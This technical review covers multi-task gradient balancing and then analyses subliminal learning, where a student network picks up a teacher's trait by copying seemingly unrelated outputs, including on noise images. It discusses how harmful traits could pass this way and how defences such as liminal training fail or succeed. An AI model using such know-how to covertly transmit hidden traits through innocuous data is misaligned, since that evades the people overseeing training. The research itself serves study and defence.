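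In the example where the slow task starts below its target, the gradients have lengths 6 and 1 and an inner product of −1.5, so their cosine is −0.25. The slow task's error grows at a rate of 0.5 under ordinary training but shrinks at a rate of 0.94 with PCGrad, almost as fast as if the tasks were separate. For two conflicting tasks, PCGrad cancels the cross-task effect and multiplies each task's own speed by one minus the squared cosine. Both speeds change by the same factor, so the fast task stays four times as fast as the slow one.

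If the slow task starts above its target, the inner product is +1.5 and PCGrad leaves the gradients unchanged. It also leaves perpendicular gradients unchanged, however unequal their lengths. The table compares four methods on perpendicular gradients of lengths 6 and 1.

| Method | How it combines the gradients | Fall in the two losses, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Adds them | 36 to 1 |
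| PCGrad | Removes conflicts, then adds them | 36 to 1 |
| IMTL-G | Finds a sum with equal projections onto all of them | 6 to 1 |
| MGDA | Finds their shortest weighted average | 1 to 1 |

MGDA can overcorrect. When both tasks start above their targets in the example, the shortest weighted average of the gradients is the slow task's gradient, so the fast task gets no weight. On NYUv2, MGDA did about as well as a separate network on surface orientation, better on two of the five measures and worse on three. However, it scored 30.5 on labelling objects, compared with 38.3 for a separate network.

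*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this account of PCGrad. A single network learned to classify one of two overlapping digits and reconstruct the other, two tasks with very different gradient lengths. On average, it performed 9.0% worse than separate networks with equal weights, 8.2% worse with PCGrad and 2.1% worse with CAGrad. CAGrad also limits conflict, but it balanced these tasks better.

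Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to conflict combined with unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, not to conflict alone. Together, these make a step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other more, than the gradients predict. Their theorem about when one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step also requires a large enough learning rate, so it applies to steps for which the first-order kernel equation may be inaccurate. With gradient lengths of 6 and 1, the theorem requires a cosine of at most −0.32, so it would not cover the example above.

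With more than two tasks, PCGrad's result depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad chooses at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced CAGrad, points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also takes the importance of random ordering as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

The optimiser complicates all these methods. Adam typically takes 90% of its momentum from earlier steps, so its update can conflict with a task even if the latest combined gradient does not. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this on CityScapes in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*. Their figures are mixed, although they conclude that less momentum consistently improves results. Without momentum, Nash-MTL with Adam improved from 24.9% to 20.7%, while MGDA with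 AdamW worsened from 6.4% to 10.2%.

Changing the optimiser had a larger effect. Muon, which gives the main directions of a weight matrix's update equal strength, took Nash-MTL from 24.9% to −4.2% and CAGrad from 12.4% to −2.4%. Zhou and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, equalising the directions this way strengthens weak tasks relative to dominant ones. The optimiser can therefore do part of the balancing, and eigenvalues computed for plain gradient descent do not describe that part.

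### Do fixed weights do as well?

The comparisons so far use equal weights as the baseline. A fairer baseline is a weighted sum of losses with tuned, fixed weights. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) tried 20 sets of fixed weights on each of three benchmarks, including NuScenes, a large driving dataset. Gama and Grassi took their fixed weights from the late stages of runs with adaptive methods. The table again gives the average loss relative to separate networks.

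| Study | Benchmark | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | NuScenes | 1.1% | −0.4% | 0.6% |
| | CityScapes | 10.6% | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| | NYUv2 | 1.0% | −6.7% | −6.4% |
| Gama and Grassi | Digits | 9.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| | CityScapes | 5.3% | −0.1% | −0.6% |
| | QM9 | 135.7% | 53.7% | 53.6% |

Well-chosen fixed weights match the adaptive methods almost everywhere, so the objection is largely right about final performance. The figures of Yang and colleagues somewhat favour fixed weights, because they report the best of 20 trials. The search is also slow, since one NuScenes run takes 156 hours and 20 take more than 3,000. Gama and Grassi avoided a search but needed an adaptive run to find the weights. On QM9, weights from a run with a different learning rate gave unstable results, with losses from about 50% to 95%.

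The kernel suggests why constant task weights can be enough. If the block matrix stays constant during training, so do the weights that balance its diagonal. Gama and Grassi found that the adaptive weights did settle later in training. Yang and colleagues found that task gradients tended to have similar lengths when fixed weights worked well. Rescaling a loss cannot change the angle between two gradients at a given point, so these gains must start from better balance rather than from less conflict between gradients.

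Equal weights can suffice when the tasks are alike. When Gama and Grassi trained a network to classify both digits, or to reconstruct both, the adaptive methods mostly assigned nearly equal weights and gained almost nothing over fixed equal weights. They also argue that equal weights do worse when the average cosine between the task gradients and their mean is low. This cosine was about 0.7 on the easier two-task problems, 0.45 on three-task CityScapes and 0.3 on QM9. But for k perpendicular gradients of equal length it is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for QM9's eleven. Much of the trend may therefore come from the number of tasks.

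More recent comparisons agree that equal weights are a poor baseline but don't establish a single best method. *SIMS* (2026) found that equal weights performed worst among the loss-combining methods it tested on CityScapes, NYUv2 and PASCAL-Context. On pairs of overlapping digits, *MOON* (2026) reports average accuracies of 95.7% for its own method, 95.4% for FAMO with Adam, 95.1% for a plain weighted sum with Muon, and 94.8% for MGDA with Adam.

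The newest comparison, *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues, 2026), tested fixed weights against MGDA and other adaptive methods in single-task models with several losses, up to 100 in one case. Whether the adaptive methods helped depended strongly on which method was used, how the objective was split into losses and how the losses were normalised. This is only indirect evidence about separate tasks, but it gives no reason to skip tuning the fixed weights. *NTKMTL* did not include tuned fixed weights among its baselines, so its results show an advantage over equal weights but not over the best fixed weights.

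### Choosing which tasks to train together

Positive weights can weaken or strengthen interference but cannot change the sign of a cross-task kernel. If two tasks persistently harm each other, the remaining option is to separate them. Such harm is common in fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all 45 pairs of ten language datasets. Training on a pair was worse than training on one dataset for 20 pairs with full fine-tuning and for 27 with LoRA.

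Testing every combination by training is impractical with many tasks. The lookahead in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* measures the effect of single steps, whereas a linearised model can estimate the outcome of a whole run. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, use it in a method called Grad-TAG:

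1. Train one network on all the tasks.
2. Compute the gradient of the output for every training example and project it to a few hundred dimensions.
3. For many random subsets of tasks, fit a logistic regression with these gradients as its inputs. This trains the linearised model on that subset without further backpropagation.
4. For each pair of tasks, average the first task's estimated performance over all the subsets that contain both.
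5. Group the tasks so that the average affinity within groups is as high as possible.

The regression includes the cross-task kernels automatically, because examples from different tasks share the same parameters. On a social network with 100 labelling tasks, the estimated affinities were within 2.7% of those from full training and took 33 times less computation. The 2.7% is a ratio of squared distances, so the unsquared error is about 16%. Grouping also depends on differences between affinities, which can be much smaller than the affinities themselves. More relevantly, the groups gave about the same accuracy as those from methods that need more computation.

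A version that starts from the pretrained model estimated fine-tuning losses on the ten language datasets to within 5%, using 105 times less computation than fine-tuning. Training one adapter per group and combining their outputs then raised average accuracy by up to 10% over a single adapter. Some of that gain may come from having several adapters rather than from the grouping.

Tasks can share some layers of the backbone and not others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, repeat the estimate layer by layer, so that similar tasks share more layers than dissimilar ones. They first train a model on all the tasks in a group, so the linearisation has to cover only the distance from that model to one fine-tuned on some of the tasks. When the weights had moved by 10%, the squared error of the linearised outputs was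 4.6% of their squared size in Qwen-3-1.7B and 0.3% in CodeLlama-34B. A calculation that starts from a jointly trained model may miss interference that occurred earlier in training.

On twelve graph algorithms, the branching network scored 3.7% higher than a single shared network. It also scored 1.2% higher than the best earlier grouping and branching methods, with 48% less GPU time. It grouped breadth-first search with Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm that shares 75% of its intermediate-step labels with breadth-first search.

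## Distillation from a teacher with the same starting point

Unlike joint training, distillation involves two networks, a teacher and a student. If both start from the same weights, the student can learn the teacher's task by copying outputs that seem unrelated to it. The cross-task kernel determines both how the teacher's training changes those outputs and how copying them changes the student.

### Copying the task outputs

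In ordinary distillation, the student copies the outputs that the teacher uses for the task. With squared loss and a constant kernel, the closed-form solution for a whole run still applies, with the teacher's outputs in place of the labels. Let f₀ be the student's function at the start, f_T the teacher's function and X the set of training inputs. If K(X, X) is invertible, the student ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ [f_T(X) − f₀(X)]

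Distillation here is kernel regression on the teacher's outputs. On the training inputs X, the student reproduces those outputs exactly, including the teacher's mistakes. The student's own kernel determines its predictions on other inputs, so two students can match the same teacher on X and still disagree elsewhere.

Many distillation methods use the true labels as well. Panahi, Rahbar and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Knowledge Transfer in Kernel Regime*, studied a very wide two-layer student with fixed output weights. Its loss is the squared error on the labels plus λ times the squared distance between its hidden features and the teacher's. On each training input, the student's output approaches

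(a y + λ b) / (a + λ)

where y is the label, a is the mean square of the output weights, and b is the output that these weights would produce from the teacher's features. If a = 1, y = 1 and b = 0.8, then λ = 3 gives an output of 0.85. A larger λ also raises the guaranteed minimum speed of convergence, so relying more on an imperfect teacher makes learning faster but less accurate.

The theorem of Panahi and colleagues assumes that the student's features start very close to the trained teacher's, for instance because the student starts with a copy of the trained teacher's weights. In subliminal learning, the student starts with the weights the teacher had before training.

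### The digit experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. Most of their experiments used language models, but they also reproduced the effect in a small classifier of MNIST digits, where the outputs for the task and the outputs that the student copies are separate. The experiment has five steps:

1. Create a network with random weights, ten digit logits and three auxiliary outputs, and save a copy to use as the student.
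2. Train the original on labelled digits, using only the digit logits in the loss. This network is the teacher.
3. Feed the teacher images of random noise and record its auxiliary outputs.
4. Train the student to produce the same auxiliary outputs on the same noise.
5. Test the student's digit logits on real digits.

The student has seen no digits, labels or digit logits from the teacher, yet *Subliminal Learning* reported an accuracy of more than 50%, where guessing would give about 10%. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They trained the teacher on 50,000 digits and the student on 60,000 noise images, each for five epochs with the Adam optimiser. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3%, with a standard deviation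 of 10.5 points, and ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

The auxiliary outputs carry information about the digits because they depend on the backbone. The teacher's loss does not include them, so their weights W_h stay the same, but training changes the features that W_h is applied to. When the student learns to match the new auxiliary outputs, its features have to change too.

The student's digit head W_z keeps its random starting weights throughout training. It becomes useful because the teacher started with the same W_z and adapted its features to that head. A student that acquires similar features can therefore classify digits with the untrained head.

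Distillation from a teacher with the same starting point works only if the backbone's weight matrices change. When *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* trained only the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its input, accuracy stayed near 10%. The paper also found the effect with plain stochastic gradient descent, so it does not depend on Adam.

### The theorem of Cloud and colleagues

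Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student's first training step cannot move it away from the teacher. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the argument for the digit experiment.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the teacher's movement away from them. Let J be the Jacobian of the auxiliary outputs on a noise input, evaluated at θ₀. To first order, training has changed the teacher's auxiliary outputs by JΔ. The student's error is therefore −JΔ, and with half the squared error as its loss, its first gradient step is

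δ = η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's movement is

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's training left the auxiliary outputs on that input unchanged to first order. With a batch of noise inputs, the result is an average of such squares, so it is also nonnegative.

Moving towards the teacher is not the same as getting better at the task. But suppose the teacher took a single gradient step on a task loss L with learning rate η_T, so that Δ = −η_T ∇L. Then the student's step changes the same loss by

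∇L · δ = −(η/η_T) |JΔ|²

The student's task loss falls or stays the same, even though the student has no labels. The argument works for any differentiable loss, so the student could equally learn something harmful from the teacher's step.

The proof depends on these conditions:

| Condition | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and starting weights | J has to describe both the change in the teacher's outputs and the student's step |
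| A single teacher step | Otherwise Δ need not point along −∇L |
| Small steps | The argument is first-order |
| Plain gradient descent | Rescaling each parameter's step can change the sign of δ · Δ |
| Copying the outputs directly | Sampling from or filtering the outputs changes the student's error |

If the condition on the teacher's step fails, the student can move towards the teacher and still get worse at the task at first. Suppose there are two parameters and the task gradient at the start is (−1, 0), but after many steps on a curved loss the teacher has moved by Δ = (1, 2). If J = (−0.5, 1), then JΔ = 1.5 and the student moves by η × (−0.75, 1.5). This step's inner product with Δ is 2.25η, so the student moves towards the teacher, but the task loss initially rises by 0.75η.

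The task loss still falls when each parameter has its own fixed step size, provided the teacher and student use the same step sizes. Adam does not meet this condition because its step sizes depend on past gradients, which differ between the two networks. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover most of the digit experiments.

The conditions are also not necessary for the effect. Brockers and colleagues found transfer between digit classifiers with different starting weights in their hidden layers, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining (2026)* found it between language models with different initial weights.

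### The chained kernel

The theorem describes movement in parameter space. Li and colleagues rewrite it in terms of outputs, which shows how much the student's prediction changes on a given input. They consider a teacher that takes one step on the task output z at an input x_o, and a student that takes one step on the auxiliary output h at a noise input x_u.

Let r be the derivative of the task loss with respect to z(x_o). The teacher's step changes its auxiliary output at x_u by

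−η_T K_hz(x_u, x_o) r

The student still has the old auxiliary output, so its error is the negative of this change, η_T K_hz(x_u, x_o) r. A gradient step on that error changes the student's z(x_o) by

−η η_T K_zh(x_o, x_u) K_hz(x_u, x_o) r

The product of the two cross-task kernels is the chained kernel. Because both networks start with the same weights, K_hz(x_u, x_o) is the transpose of K_zh(x_o, x_u). Writing M for K_zh(x_o, x_u), we get

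change in z(x_o) ≈ −η η_T M Mᵀ r

and the student's task loss at x_o changes by

−η η_T |Mᵀr|²

Any matrix of the form MMᵀ is positive semi-definite, so the student's change in z(x_o) cannot oppose the direction that lowers the teacher's loss there. In a digit classifier trained with cross-entropy, to first order, the log-probability of the correct digit at x_o therefore cannot fall.

Inserting the factorisation of the cross-task kernel gives

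M Mᵀ = W_z K_g(x_o, x_u) W_hᵀ W_h K_g(x_u, x_o) W_zᵀ

From right to left, the teacher's error passes through W_z into the features at x_o, and the feature kernel K_g gives the resulting change in the features at x_u. W_h maps that change to auxiliary outputs. When the student copies these outputs, W_hᵀ maps the error back to the features at x_u, K_g gives the resulting change at x_o, and W_z maps that change to task outputs.

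The auxiliary head thus appears once as W_h and once as W_hᵀ, which explains why the student can learn something systematic through random weights. For a single task output, a random head is as likely to make the cross-task kernel negative as positive, but the chained kernel contains the square of the cross-task kernel, which cannot be negative.

### A worked example

The two-by-two example, with frozen heads w_z = (1, 1) and w_h = (1, −0.5) and a cross-task kernel of 0.5, extends to distillation. The task input is now x_o = (1, 1), the noise input is x_u = (1, 0), and the backbone matrix B again starts as the identity.

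The teacher takes one step on z at x_o with a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its output at x_o is initially 2, so the loss derivative is −1, and B's rows become (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1). This raises the teacher's z(x_o) to 2.4 and its h(x_u) from 1 to 1.05.

The student, whose B is still the identity, now takes one step to bring its own h(x_u) from 1 towards 1.05, also at a learning rate of 0.1. Its error is −0.05, and its B becomes a matrix with rows (1.005, 0) and (−0.0025, 1). Its z(x_o) is now 2.0025. The chained kernel predicts the same rise:

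0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5² × 1 = 0.0025

If we change w_h to (−1, 0.5), the teacher's h(x_u) goes from −1 to −1.05, so the student has to lower h instead of raising it. The cross-task kernel is now −0.5. Lowering h therefore raises z, and z(x_o) again goes up by 0.0025.

The guarantee covers only the input the teacher trained on. The table compares the changes in z at that input with those at two other inputs. The last column is for a student that takes one step on the sum of its losses at (1, 0) and a second noise input, (0, 1).

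| Input | Change in the teacher's z | Student copies h at (1, 0) | Student copies h at (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.4 | +0.0025 | +0.005 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | +0.2 | −0.0025 | +0.0025 |

With one noise input, the student's output at (−1, 1) changes although the teacher's did not, and at (−1, 2) their outputs move in opposite directions. The teacher's step was on x_o, but we measure the student at these other inputs, so the two kernels in the chain are not transposes of each other and their product can have either sign.

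With both noise inputs, the student's changes are exactly 1/80 of the teacher's at all three inputs. The distortion disappears because (1, 0) and (0, 1) together cover every direction in the input space. This suggests why a student needs many noise images to learn digits, though a real network is not linear and will not reproduce the teacher's pattern exactly.

If the teacher takes one step on a whole batch of digits, the guarantee applies to the average loss over the batch, so the student may get worse on some digits. Test images are not in the batch, so neither the theorem nor the chained kernel guarantees any improvement in test accuracy. Such an improvement also requires the student's changes on the training digits to carry over to new ones.

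### How much fits through a few auxiliary outputs

With m auxiliary outputs and n features, the n × n matrix W_hᵀW_h in the middle of the chained kernel has rank at most m. For any one noise input, the teacher's step can therefore affect the student along at most m directions in feature space. With a softmax over the auxiliary outputs, as in Kitkana and Arora's experiment, the limit is m − 1, because adding the same amount to every output leaves the softmax unchanged. With only one output, the student learns nothing because the softmax is always 1.

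We can also estimate the size of the effect. Suppose the task has one output, all head rows are random vectors of length one, and the feature kernel is κ times the identity. A student that copies the task output itself, and trains only its backbone, has a chained kernel of κ². Copying the auxiliary outputs gives κ² times the sum of m squared inner products between w_z and the rows of W_h. The squared entries of a random unit vector with n entries add up to one, so each squared inner product averages 1/n. The one-step effect is therefore on average

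m/n

of the effect of direct distillation. If the student instead copied all n features, W_hᵀW_h would be the identity, and the average ratio would be m/n for any feature kernel.

This ratio is 3/256, or 1.2%, in Kitkana and Arora's network. It is 20% in Li and colleagues' experiment, which used 20 auxiliary outputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For a single task output, the ratio's standard deviation across random heads is about √(2/m) times its mean, or 82% of the mean with three auxiliary outputs. This variation may be one reason accuracy differed so much between seeds.

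Li and colleagues argue that a random head with enough outputs makes W_hᵀW_h nearly a multiple of the identity, so that no feature direction is lost. This approximation holds only when there are many more outputs than features. With 20 outputs and 100 features, 80 directions are lost, and even with 100 outputs the eigenvalues typically range from almost zero to about four times their average.

Yet the students needed far fewer outputs than that. When Li and colleagues varied m from 1 to 100, accuracy rose sharply at first and levelled off between 5 and 10 outputs. The best students reached about 83%, compared with 96% for the teacher. Li and colleagues infer that digits depend on only a few directions in feature space.

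A second explanation is the number of noise images. The rank limit applies to each noise input separately. Different inputs activate different ReLU neurons, so K_g varies between inputs, and the combined effects of many inputs can cover far more than m directions. Brockers and colleagues tested this trade-off using 256-feature networks, with the teacher and student sharing all their starting weights. Students reached 83% with one auxiliary output and enough noise images, but with only 1,000 noise images per epoch, adding auxiliary outputs stopped helping once students reached 29%.

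The result for one output would be hard to explain if the rank limit applied to the whole run. If a student could shift its ten logits along only one fixed direction, large shifts would nearly always make it choose either the digit with the highest entry in that direction or the digit with the lowest. Its accuracy could then hardly rise much above 20%.

### From one step to a whole run

One step has a small effect, but the student keeps training until its auxiliary outputs match the teacher's. If the kernel stays constant and the loss is squared error, the closed-form solution gives the final value of z, where the targets for h are the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise inputs.

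The theorem also extends to a student trained for many steps. The student's weights end at θ₀ + PΔ, where P projects the teacher's movement Δ onto the parameter directions that affect the auxiliary outputs on the noise inputs. The inner product of PΔ and Δ is |PΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the guarantee still holds. It can fail if the Jacobian changes during training.

In the two-by-two example, a student that trains to convergence on both noise inputs raises z(x_o) by 0.04, a tenth of the teacher's 0.4. That fraction is the squared cosine between the two heads. More noise inputs cannot increase this fraction, because the backbone is linear and its feature kernel is always a multiple of the identity. With a linear backbone and m random auxiliary heads, the student would recover an average of m/n of the teacher's change, however long it trained.

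A network with ReLU neurons can recover much more. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) mainly study quantum models, but they also ran the digit experiment on ordinary networks. One had 128 hidden neurons, six auxiliary outputs and about 102,500 parameters. Its student trained on 102,400 noise images, so it had to match 614,400 numbers, about six times its parameter count. Many of these constraints overlap, and the student cannot detect the teacher's changes to W_z because W_z does not affect h. Still, the auxiliary outputs revealed nearly all of the teacher's parameter changes that mattered for the task, and the student's accuracy was close to the teacher's.

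Zhang and Chen measure this with the projection PΔ. They take the parameter direction that matters for the behaviour and divide the component of PΔ along it by that of Δ. In practice, they keep the calculation stable by adding a small constant to the kernel matrix before inverting it.

The fraction can be small even when both networks share their starting weights. In a second experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a network on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, then continued the teacher's training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network without the swap and copied only the teacher's digit logits on digit images. In a network with four hidden neurons, the digit logits revealed about 11% of the relevant movement, and the student made the swap 41% as often as the teacher, with a standard error of 16 points. In two small convolutional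 networks, both figures were close to zero.

All of these results are consistent with the theorem, because it allows the inner product to be arbitrarily small. The fraction ranked the architectures correctly but greatly underestimated transfer in the four-neuron network, so it is more useful for comparing architectures than for predicting how much transfer will occur.

### When the teacher moves too far

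A linear approximation around the starting weights becomes less reliable as the teacher moves further from them. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate while keeping the student's training the same. Student accuracy first rose with the distance the teacher moved, because a better teacher produces a clearer signal, but fell beyond a certain distance. They explain that the Jacobian then changes too much along the way, and the student can match the auxiliary outputs by moving in directions that do not help with digits.

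A wide feature layer can also prevent transfer. Brockers and colleagues varied the number of features from 1 to about 10,000, with ten auxiliary outputs and identical starting weights. As the number of features grew, student accuracy first improved and then collapsed, while the teacher remained accurate. The ratio m/n falls to 0.1% at 10,000 features, so some decline would be expected. But when Brockers and colleagues froze the student's auxiliary head, accuracy fell much more slowly.

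Most of the collapse therefore came from changes in W_h during the student's training. With many features, the gradient for W_h is noisier, and W_h drifts away from the teacher's version. The student then backpropagates its errors through a different matrix from the one that produced the teacher's outputs, so the chained kernel loses the form MMᵀ.

### What Li and colleagues assume about many steps

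An actual teacher takes thousands of steps on many different digits. To extend the chained kernel to this case, Li and colleagues write the teacher's movement as the sum of its steps and ask how each step affects the student's output at one image x_o. The sum has three parts:

| Part | Sign of its effect | How Li and colleagues treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher steps on x_o, calculated with the student's current Jacobian | Has the form MMᵀ | As the lasting signal |
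| Correction for the difference between the student's current Jacobian at x_o and the teacher's when it took those steps | Either | As noise that averages out |
| Teacher steps on all other images | Either | As noise that averages out |

On this account, the noise can exceed the signal in any one step, but over many steps the signal accumulates and the noise cancels. Their experiment measured how far each student step moved the logits in the direction that lowers the task loss. Over 1,500 steps, the values fluctuated but stayed positive on the whole.

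The algebra doesn't show that the other two parts average out, and the assumption is implausible for the steps on other images. A teacher learns to recognise a new 7 mostly from other 7s, so its steps on those images should have a consistent effect on the new one. Student accuracy is measured on test images, which were never in the teacher's training set. For these images, the part with the form MMᵀ is empty, and everything the student learns about them must come from the part that the account treats as noise.

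The signal is not guaranteed to help the student, because MMᵀ multiplies the teacher's loss derivatives from earlier steps, which can differ from the derivative of the student's current loss. A positive semi-definite matrix guarantees a helpful direction only when the same vector appears on both sides of it.

The formula also ignores how far the student has already moved. The student's error depends on θ_T − θ, where θ denotes its current parameters, but the formula uses θ_T − θ₀. The two are nearly equal early in training. Later, the formula overstates how strongly the auxiliary outputs still move the student's parameters.

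### Measuring and removing the alignment

Kitkana and Arora tested directly whether the student's updates stay aligned with the task. At each step, they computed the gradients of the student's auxiliary loss on the current noise batch and of its digit loss on 10,000 held-out digits. This measure includes the effects of all the teacher's steps, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about noise.

Across the 100 seeds, the cosine between the two gradients averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. The network has about 270,000 parameters, and two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a cosine of about ±0.002. The gradients were therefore almost perpendicular, but more aligned than unrelated directions would typically be.

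Such a small cosine can matter because it is usually positive, so its effect adds up over the student's roughly 295 steps. If the steps were equally long and followed the gradient, an average cosine of 0.0075 would move the student 2.2 step lengths in the direction that lowers the digit loss. With random signs, cosines of the same size would typically add up to only about 0.13 step lengths. The digit loss also fell fastest early in training, when the alignment was highest.

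To test whether the alignment causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the auxiliary gradient and the digit gradient had a positive inner product, they subtracted from the auxiliary gradient its projection onto the digit gradient. This reverses PCGrad, which subtracts the projection when the inner product is negative.

| Training | Average digit accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
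| Ordinary distillation | 55.3% | 10.5 points |
| Helpful component removed | 10.1% | 1.3 points |

The students learned the auxiliary outputs as quickly as before, but their digit accuracy fell to chance. This is strong evidence that the first-order effect drives the transfer in this network. Accuracy fell this far even though the projection used only one batch of held-out digits to estimate the digit gradient, and even though Adam rescales the gradient afterwards, which could have restored some of the helpful component.

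However, the intervention removed the component when it helped and kept it when it did harm, and the digit loss rose markedly as a result. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from the harmful steps that remained. Removing the component regardless of its sign would separate their effect from that of losing the helpful steps.

Kitkana and Arora also tested liminal training, a proposed defence that Yanagisawa and colleagues (2025) had found effective in small language models. It adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to their starting values. In the digit experiment, the penalty applied to the auxiliary outputs at full strength for the first epoch, then declined to zero by the end of training. It reduced the alignment in the first epoch, but the students still reached 49.0% on average.

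The kernel analysis suggests that the penalty failed because it left the link between the auxiliary outputs and the digit logits intact. The penalty reduces the student's error on the auxiliary outputs, which slows learning. As it fades, the student returns to the teacher's original targets, and in the kernel regime its endpoint depends on those targets rather than on the path it took during training. The projection does break the link, but it requires the gradient of the ability to be kept out, which someone worried about an unknown trait does not have.

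## Where explanations of subliminal learning disagree

When teacher and student share all their starting weights, the kernel analysis shows that the student's first training step does not move it away from the teacher. Researchers disagree about whether the shared start is necessary, why students learn better from random noise than from real images, and whether the same explanation applies to language models. They disagree partly because some experiments changed several variables at once.

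### Which starting weights have to match

Li and colleagues call shared initialisation "a strict prerequisite". Their student classified 75.16% of digits correctly when it started from the teacher's initial weights, but 9.52% when the teacher had started from different ones. Brockers and colleagues instead gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and they averaged results over 20 seeds.

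| New random weights in | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Accuracy rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second or both | Lower accuracy, but transfer returns with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Very little transfer |
| Digit head | Chance accuracy for any number of auxiliary outputs |

The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues say that their teacher started from a different initial state but do not mention keeping the heads the same. They also did not test a case in which only the backbone differed. If the digit heads differed, the student would have scored about 10% however well it had learned the teacher's features.

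Brockers and colleagues prove this last point. The student's digit head is random, and distillation never trains it. Every ordering of its ten rows was equally likely at the start, and for any image, only a tenth of the orderings give the correct digit the highest score. The average accuracy over random heads is therefore exactly 10%, although a single student can exceed 20% by luck. The 9.52% accuracy is expected with mismatched digit heads, so it isn't evidence that the hidden layers have to match.

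### Learning features through matching heads

Brockers and colleagues argue that the student learns the teacher's features because it has to reproduce projections of them. If both networks have the same auxiliary head W_h, reproducing the teacher's auxiliary outputs makes the student's features agree with the teacher's along the rows of W_h. If the student's digit head also matches the teacher's, it can then use whatever digit information those directions contain.

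The closed-form solution for a whole training run gives the same result. Suppose both heads are frozen and the student's feature kernel is a scalar kernel times the identity. Let g_S be the student's features on a noise image before distillation and g_T the trained teacher's. When the student has fitted the auxiliary outputs, its features on that image are

g_S + P (g_T − g_S), with P = W_hᵀ (W_h W_hᵀ)⁻¹ W_h

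P is the projection onto the span of the auxiliary head's rows. This formula does not require g_S and g_T to come from the same starting weights, but the single-step guarantee does, because only then are the two cross-task kernels in the chain transposes of each other. Shared hidden layers are therefore sufficient for that guarantee but not necessary for transfer.

For example, suppose there are two features and the digit head has a single output with weights (1, −1). The teacher's features are (4, 1), so its output is 3. The student starts with features (1, 2) and an output of −1.

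| Teacher's auxiliary head | Student's auxiliary head | Student's features afterwards | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 4) | −3 |

One matching auxiliary output brings the student closer to the teacher, and two matching outputs let it copy both features. With a mismatched auxiliary head, the student matches the teacher's auxiliary output perfectly but changes the wrong feature.

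With m random auxiliary outputs and n features, the projection keeps about m/n of the digit signal, or about 4% for 10 outputs and 256 features. Brockers and colleagues conclude that a student with new hidden layers needs more auxiliary outputs than there are classes, and that m should be a reasonable fraction of n. A student that shares all its starting weights can do well with just one auxiliary output if it sees enough noise images, although its accuracy eventually declines as the noise increases. That result does not show how well extra noise can replace auxiliary outputs when the hidden layers differ.

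The most favourable test used 500 auxiliary outputs and five million noise images. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new hidden layers and froze the teacher's digit head and the student's auxiliary head. The student averaged 96.82% on digits and the teacher 96.86%. Since 500 random projections completely determine 256 features, this setup is close to copying the features directly. Even so, features fitted only on noise worked surprisingly well on digits.

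The teacher's and student's hidden layers do not need the same architecture. Students that shared only their heads with the teacher still learned when they had one more or one fewer hidden layer, and so did a convolutional student with about as many parameters.

The account also predicts several failures:

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New hidden layers and a new auxiliary head | No transfer | Not reported |
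| Noise added to the student's auxiliary head | The student's early updates align less with the teacher's | Close match in the first hidden layer, but a faster decline in the second |
| Student much narrower or wider than the teacher | A narrow student cannot fit the teacher's features, and a wide one overfits the noise | Both do worse |
| Very many features | Both heads drift during training | Accuracy collapses, mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifts |

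Adding noise to the head's weights should divide the alignment by √(1 + r²), where r is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the weights. When the two standard deviations are equal, the predicted alignment falls to 71% of its original value. When there are few auxiliary outputs relative to features, the formula does not depend on the number of outputs, so adding more should not repair the mismatch. In the experiment, adding more outputs helped somewhat, up to a point.

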